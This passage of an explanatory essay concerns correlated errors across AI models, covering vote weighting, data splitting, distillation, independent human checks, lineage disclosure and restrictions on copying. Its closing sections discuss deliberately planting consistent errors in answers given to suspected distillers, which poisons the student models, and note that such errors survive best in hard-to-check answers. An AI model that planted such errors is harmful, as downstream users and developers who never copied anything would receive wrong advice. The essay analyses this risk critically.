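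A milder correction worked better. It divided each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4, so five models from the same family counted as about 2.6 votes instead of five. It also gave more weight to families with at least one strong member. Accuracy rose on all three of Bugaud's tests, but only by 0.17 to 0.31 points. A program trained on questions with known answers to weigh the candidates gained 0.6 to 2.5 points.

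These methods take little work once the answers are in, but they need test questions that resemble the real work and have known answers. The measurements also go out of date whenever a vendor updates a model. Better models make fewer joint mistakes, which leaves less to measure. If two models fail together on 1% of questions, a test of 500 questions will show only about five cases. The methods don't require anyone to disclose a model's lineage. When Bugaud grouped the models by their errors alone, the groups roughly matched the real families.

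### Separate training data

Developers can also try to make models' errors less alike during training. Cohen and colleagues study the extent to which one data set can produce several models for yes-or-no decisions that don't all fail on the same person. They distinguish failures caused by the data from failures caused by random choices during training, such as the order of the examples.

If several firms each train on an independent sample, both kinds of failure become independent. Suppose a model trained on one such sample has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. The chance that three such models all reject her is 0.2³, or 0.8%, compared with 20% if the three firms share one model.

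Splitting a fixed amount of data means that each model learns from less of it. Cohen and colleagues draw on a 2024 result by Aden-Ali and others to show that this can still pay. They compare two models trained on separate halves with one model trained on everything and used twice. If n is the number of examples in each half and d measures how complicated the possible rules are, the worst-case chance that both models err is of order

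two models on separate halves: d/n

one model on all the data: (d/n) × log(n/d)

The result assumes that at least one of the possible rules classifies every case correctly. Often none does, and the benefit of splitting the data then depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. If each model trained on half the data is wrong on 10% of cases, both could be wrong on as few as 1% or as many as 10%. A single model trained on all the data might be wrong on 5%, so splitting would reduce joint failures only if both models are wrong on less than 5% of cases. Either way, each firm uses a less accurate model than it could have had.

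Running the training again on the same data, with new random choices, is cheaper in data but works only for failures caused by those choices. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for algorithms with a property called pointwise replicability. If such an algorithm makes the same random choices on two different samples, its two models give any particular person the same answer with probability at least 1 − ρ (here ρ is a measure of instability, not a correlation). If the chance that one run errs on a person is q, and q is below one half, then for at least 1 − √ρ of all possible samples

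chance that all k runs err ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 10% and ρ at 0.01, the chance that three runs all err is at most 2.7% for at least 90% of samples. Stability produces variety because, if the sample hardly affects the result, the random choices must explain most of the errors. Making new random choices therefore gives the person another chance at a correct result.

The amount of data needed for this stability grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 in this example, whereas three separate samples take only three times as much data as one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting is the better method unless a developer needs replicability for another reason.

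Neither method helps people who are missing from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 10,000 has an unusual career, and models can learn to recognise such applicants only from examples. A sample of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample may reject them. Reducing the chance of missing them to 1% takes about 46,000 records, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 92,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the number of records needed.

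Firms that adapt the same upstream model can inherit the same blind spots. Suppose an upstream model has a 10% chance of having a blind spot that makes each system adapted from it misjudge an applicant 80% of the time. Without the blind spot, each system misjudges her 5% of the time, so the average error rate is 12.5%. If three firms adapt three unrelated upstream models, the probability that all three misjudge her is 0.125³, or 0.2%. If they adapt the same model, the probability is 5.1%, even if each firm uses its own data to adapt it. Fine-tuning again with new random choices generally can't remove a blind spot in the upstream model.

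#### Several teachers and human data

A developer can depend less on any one teacher model by distilling from several. Suppose three teachers are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently, and that students copy perfectly. A student trained on the teachers' majority answers is wrong on 2.8% of questions. But all students trained this way from the same three teachers are wrong on the same 2.8%, whereas two students that each copied a different teacher would both be wrong on only 1%.

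Someone who consulted three students, each with its own teacher, and took the majority answer would also be wrong 2.8% of the time, but would see the students disagree on 27% of questions and know which answers to check. Training every student on the teachers' majority answer makes each product more accurate but hides the disagreement from its users. Developers could preserve some of that information by training students on the share of teachers that gave each answer. Real teachers share errors, so the gain in accuracy would be smaller than in this example.

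Data that people produced without a model's help can correct a teacher model's mistakes, as the true labels could in the particle-physics experiment. For a language model, such data might be expert answers, measurements or documents that aren't online. These cost far more than a teacher's answers. Human data can also contain correlated errors. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without any AI, and annotators who consult a chatbot may add its errors to the data. Developers therefore need to record who produced each answer and how they produced it.

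### Independent judgement and primary evidence

People can keep their judgement independent of a model's by writing it down before they see the model's answer. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate geographical facts and crime statistics five times. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds and others did not. Seeing them made the estimates more alike and the students more confident, but did not make the group more accurate.

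The study involved other people's estimates rather than a model's, and a good model may know more than a group of students. To see what a person gains and loses by looking at the model's answer first, suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a model on 90%, with independent errors. Suppose also that when the doctor looks first, she adopts the model's answer in half of the cases where she would have disagreed.

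| | Doctor decides first | Doctor sees the model's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Cases where the two agree | 74% | 87% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 97.3% | 93.1% |
| Model's errors that the doctor disputes, per 100 cases | 8 | 4 |

Seeing the model's answer first makes a doctor more accurate but a worse check on the model. A clinic can get both the accuracy and the check if she records her own view before seeing the model's answer, then makes her decision. The record shows where the two disagreed, even if she changes her mind. This takes time, so it makes most sense for decisions where a missed error would have serious consequences. It also works only if her first view is independent of the model. A doctor who learned the subject from the same model might repeat its mistakes.

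When several models agree, asking another one may add very little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that a vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model. It recommends better individual models or grounding, which means basing answers on source documents such as the text of the law. A person can do the same by opening the statute, the data table or the original study.

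Primary evidence, such as a statute, doesn't depend on what any model learned in training, so it can expose a mistake that all the models share. It can still be wrong, though, and a model may misread the right document. Web pages that the models find are weaker evidence because several pages may repeat one model's answer, as in the footbridge example.

Nobody can check every answer this way, but checking only the answers on which models disagree misses every mistake on which they agree. Suppose a law firm's models agree on 900 answers and 3% of those are wrong. Comparing the models will find none of these 27 mistakes. Checking 100 of the 900 at random against the original documents has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and also gives the firm an estimate of how often the models are wrong when they agree.

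### Disclosing and testing lineage

Disclosing a model's lineage lets users discount related sources and lets buyers choose unrelated ones, though it doesn't itself make models' errors less correlated. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the synthetic data section of the European Commission's 2025 template for these summaries, developers state whether they generated training data with AI, or had someone else do so, and which models produced it.

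An honest answer would reveal a model's direct teachers, and readers could then trace the lineage further back through the teachers' own summaries. But the section covers only data that someone generated for training. Developers can also collect AI text accidentally when they gather web pages, as DeepSeek says it did for V3, and often nobody knows which model wrote it. A company that names a rival's model as a teacher may also be admitting that it broke the rival's terms of use, so stricter rules against distillation could make honest disclosure less likely.

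Tests that trace a model's origins could check what developers disclose. In *Where Did This Sentence Come from?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trace individual sentences in a distilled model's reasoning. They sort the sentences into four groups by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student after distillation assign to each sentence in the same context.

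- Sentences that come from the teacher.
- Sentences that come from the original student.
- Sentences that both models could already produce and that distillation made more likely.
- Sentences that both models could already produce and that distillation did not make more likely.

Distilled models produced sentences from their teachers in situations new to them. The method needs probabilities from all three models, so it suits a developer or an auditor with legal access. An outsider who suspects that one commercial model learned from another usually has none of these probabilities. The method traces sentences rather than mistakes, so someone would still have to check which of the teacher's sentences were wrong.

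Outsiders can look for clues to a model's origin only in its answers, and developers can remove some of those clues, such as the false statements about a model's identity that Lee and colleagues look for. Rare mistakes are harder to remove because the developer has to know about them first.

For someone who only wants independent advice, measurements of which errors models share may be more useful than a record of how the models are related. Unrelated models can make the same mistakes, and a student model can lose many of its teacher's mistakes. Kim and colleagues urge the operators of public leaderboards to track correlations between models continuously. This would take little extra work, since the leaderboards already collect the models' answers.

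### Competition and limits on distillation

Developers may have their own reasons to differ from one another. According to Kim and colleagues, Raghavan (2024) models a game in which players gain by being accurate and by differing from their competitors. A player can therefore do better by using a less accurate model, or by giving more random answers, than by using the most accurate model available.

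Suppose two firms sell answers to customers who pay only for correct ones, and the firms split the customers when both are right. If both use the same model, which is right 90% of the time, each gets 45% of the possible sales. If one switches to an unrelated model that is right only 85% of the time, it wins every customer on the 8.5% of questions where it alone is right and half of them on the 76.5% where both are right, so its share rises to 46.75%. Customers gain too, because at least one firm now has the right answer 98.5% of the time instead of 90%.

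Whether competition produces variety depends on customers recognising a correct answer. They often can when they ask for working code or an original slogan. But someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may judge the answer by whether other chatbots agree. The only model that is right then looks wrong, and its developer has a reason to conform, much like a stock analyst who fears being wrong alone. Competition is therefore least likely to produce variety where shared errors are hardest to notice.

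Governments and upstream developers can also restrict distillation. The effect on shared errors depends on what the restricted developers do next. The table uses the earlier example of a teacher that gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and a student that copies some of its mistakes. It assumes that models trained without the teacher err independently of it.

| What the student's developer does | Mistakes its customers receive | Mistakes shared with the teacher |
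|---|---|---|
| Keeps distilling | 150 | 80 |
| Gathers its own data and builds an equally good model | 150 | 15 |
| Trains alone and builds a worse model | 300 | 30 |
| Leaves the market, and its customers switch to the teacher | 100 | 100 |

Only the second outcome reduces shared errors without reducing accuracy, and it is probably the most expensive for the developer. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation lets the Chinese firms they accuse develop models much faster and more cheaply. If so, effective limits would make it harder for such firms to compete, and smaller firms with less money might leave the market. In the last row, customers get more accurate answers but have one fewer supplier, and every remaining mistake is shared.

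Restrictions on unauthorised access also do not prevent permitted copying, such as when laboratories distil their own models or developers train on open models whose licences allow it. Such restrictions could therefore reduce copying between rivals while each company's own products still shared errors.

The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the copying less useful. This might even create shared errors. The consequences would depend on the kind of alteration, and the agencies' summary gives no examples.

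A company could leave out its model's reasoning or give shorter answers, which would make student models trained on those answers worse without teaching them any particular false claim. It could also add random mistakes, which would differ from one answer to the next and partly average out in training. Consistent mistakes, such as repeating the same wrong value for a constant, are more dangerous. Li and colleagues' experiments with planted errors suggest that students could learn these from a teacher model's written answers, even if the teacher made them only occasionally.

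The agencies accuse six firms of copying from the same few American models, so one such alteration could plant the same error in several student models. One of the six is Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the starting point for most new adaptations of open language models. An error planted to hinder Alibaba could end up in products from developers, including American ones, who never copied anyone. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

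Copiers would try to remove the alterations. The agencies say that the accused firms already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such defences, and developers can discard wrong mathematics answers and programs that don't run. The errors most likely to survive are therefore in answers that are hard to check, such as those involving obscure facts or professional judgement, where users are also least likely to notice them.

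Some people might receive the altered answers directly. The agencies say the accused firms send requests through resellers and services that hide who is asking, which makes it harder to tell a copier from an ordinary customer. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude, so an altered reply could have reached a customer who wanted advice.

A safer alteration would change only the wording. A company could give suspected copiers answers with an unusual but harmless pattern of phrases, then look for that pattern in rivals' models. This would do little to reduce the value of copying, but it could provide evidence of which model another was derived from without making anyone's answers less accurate.
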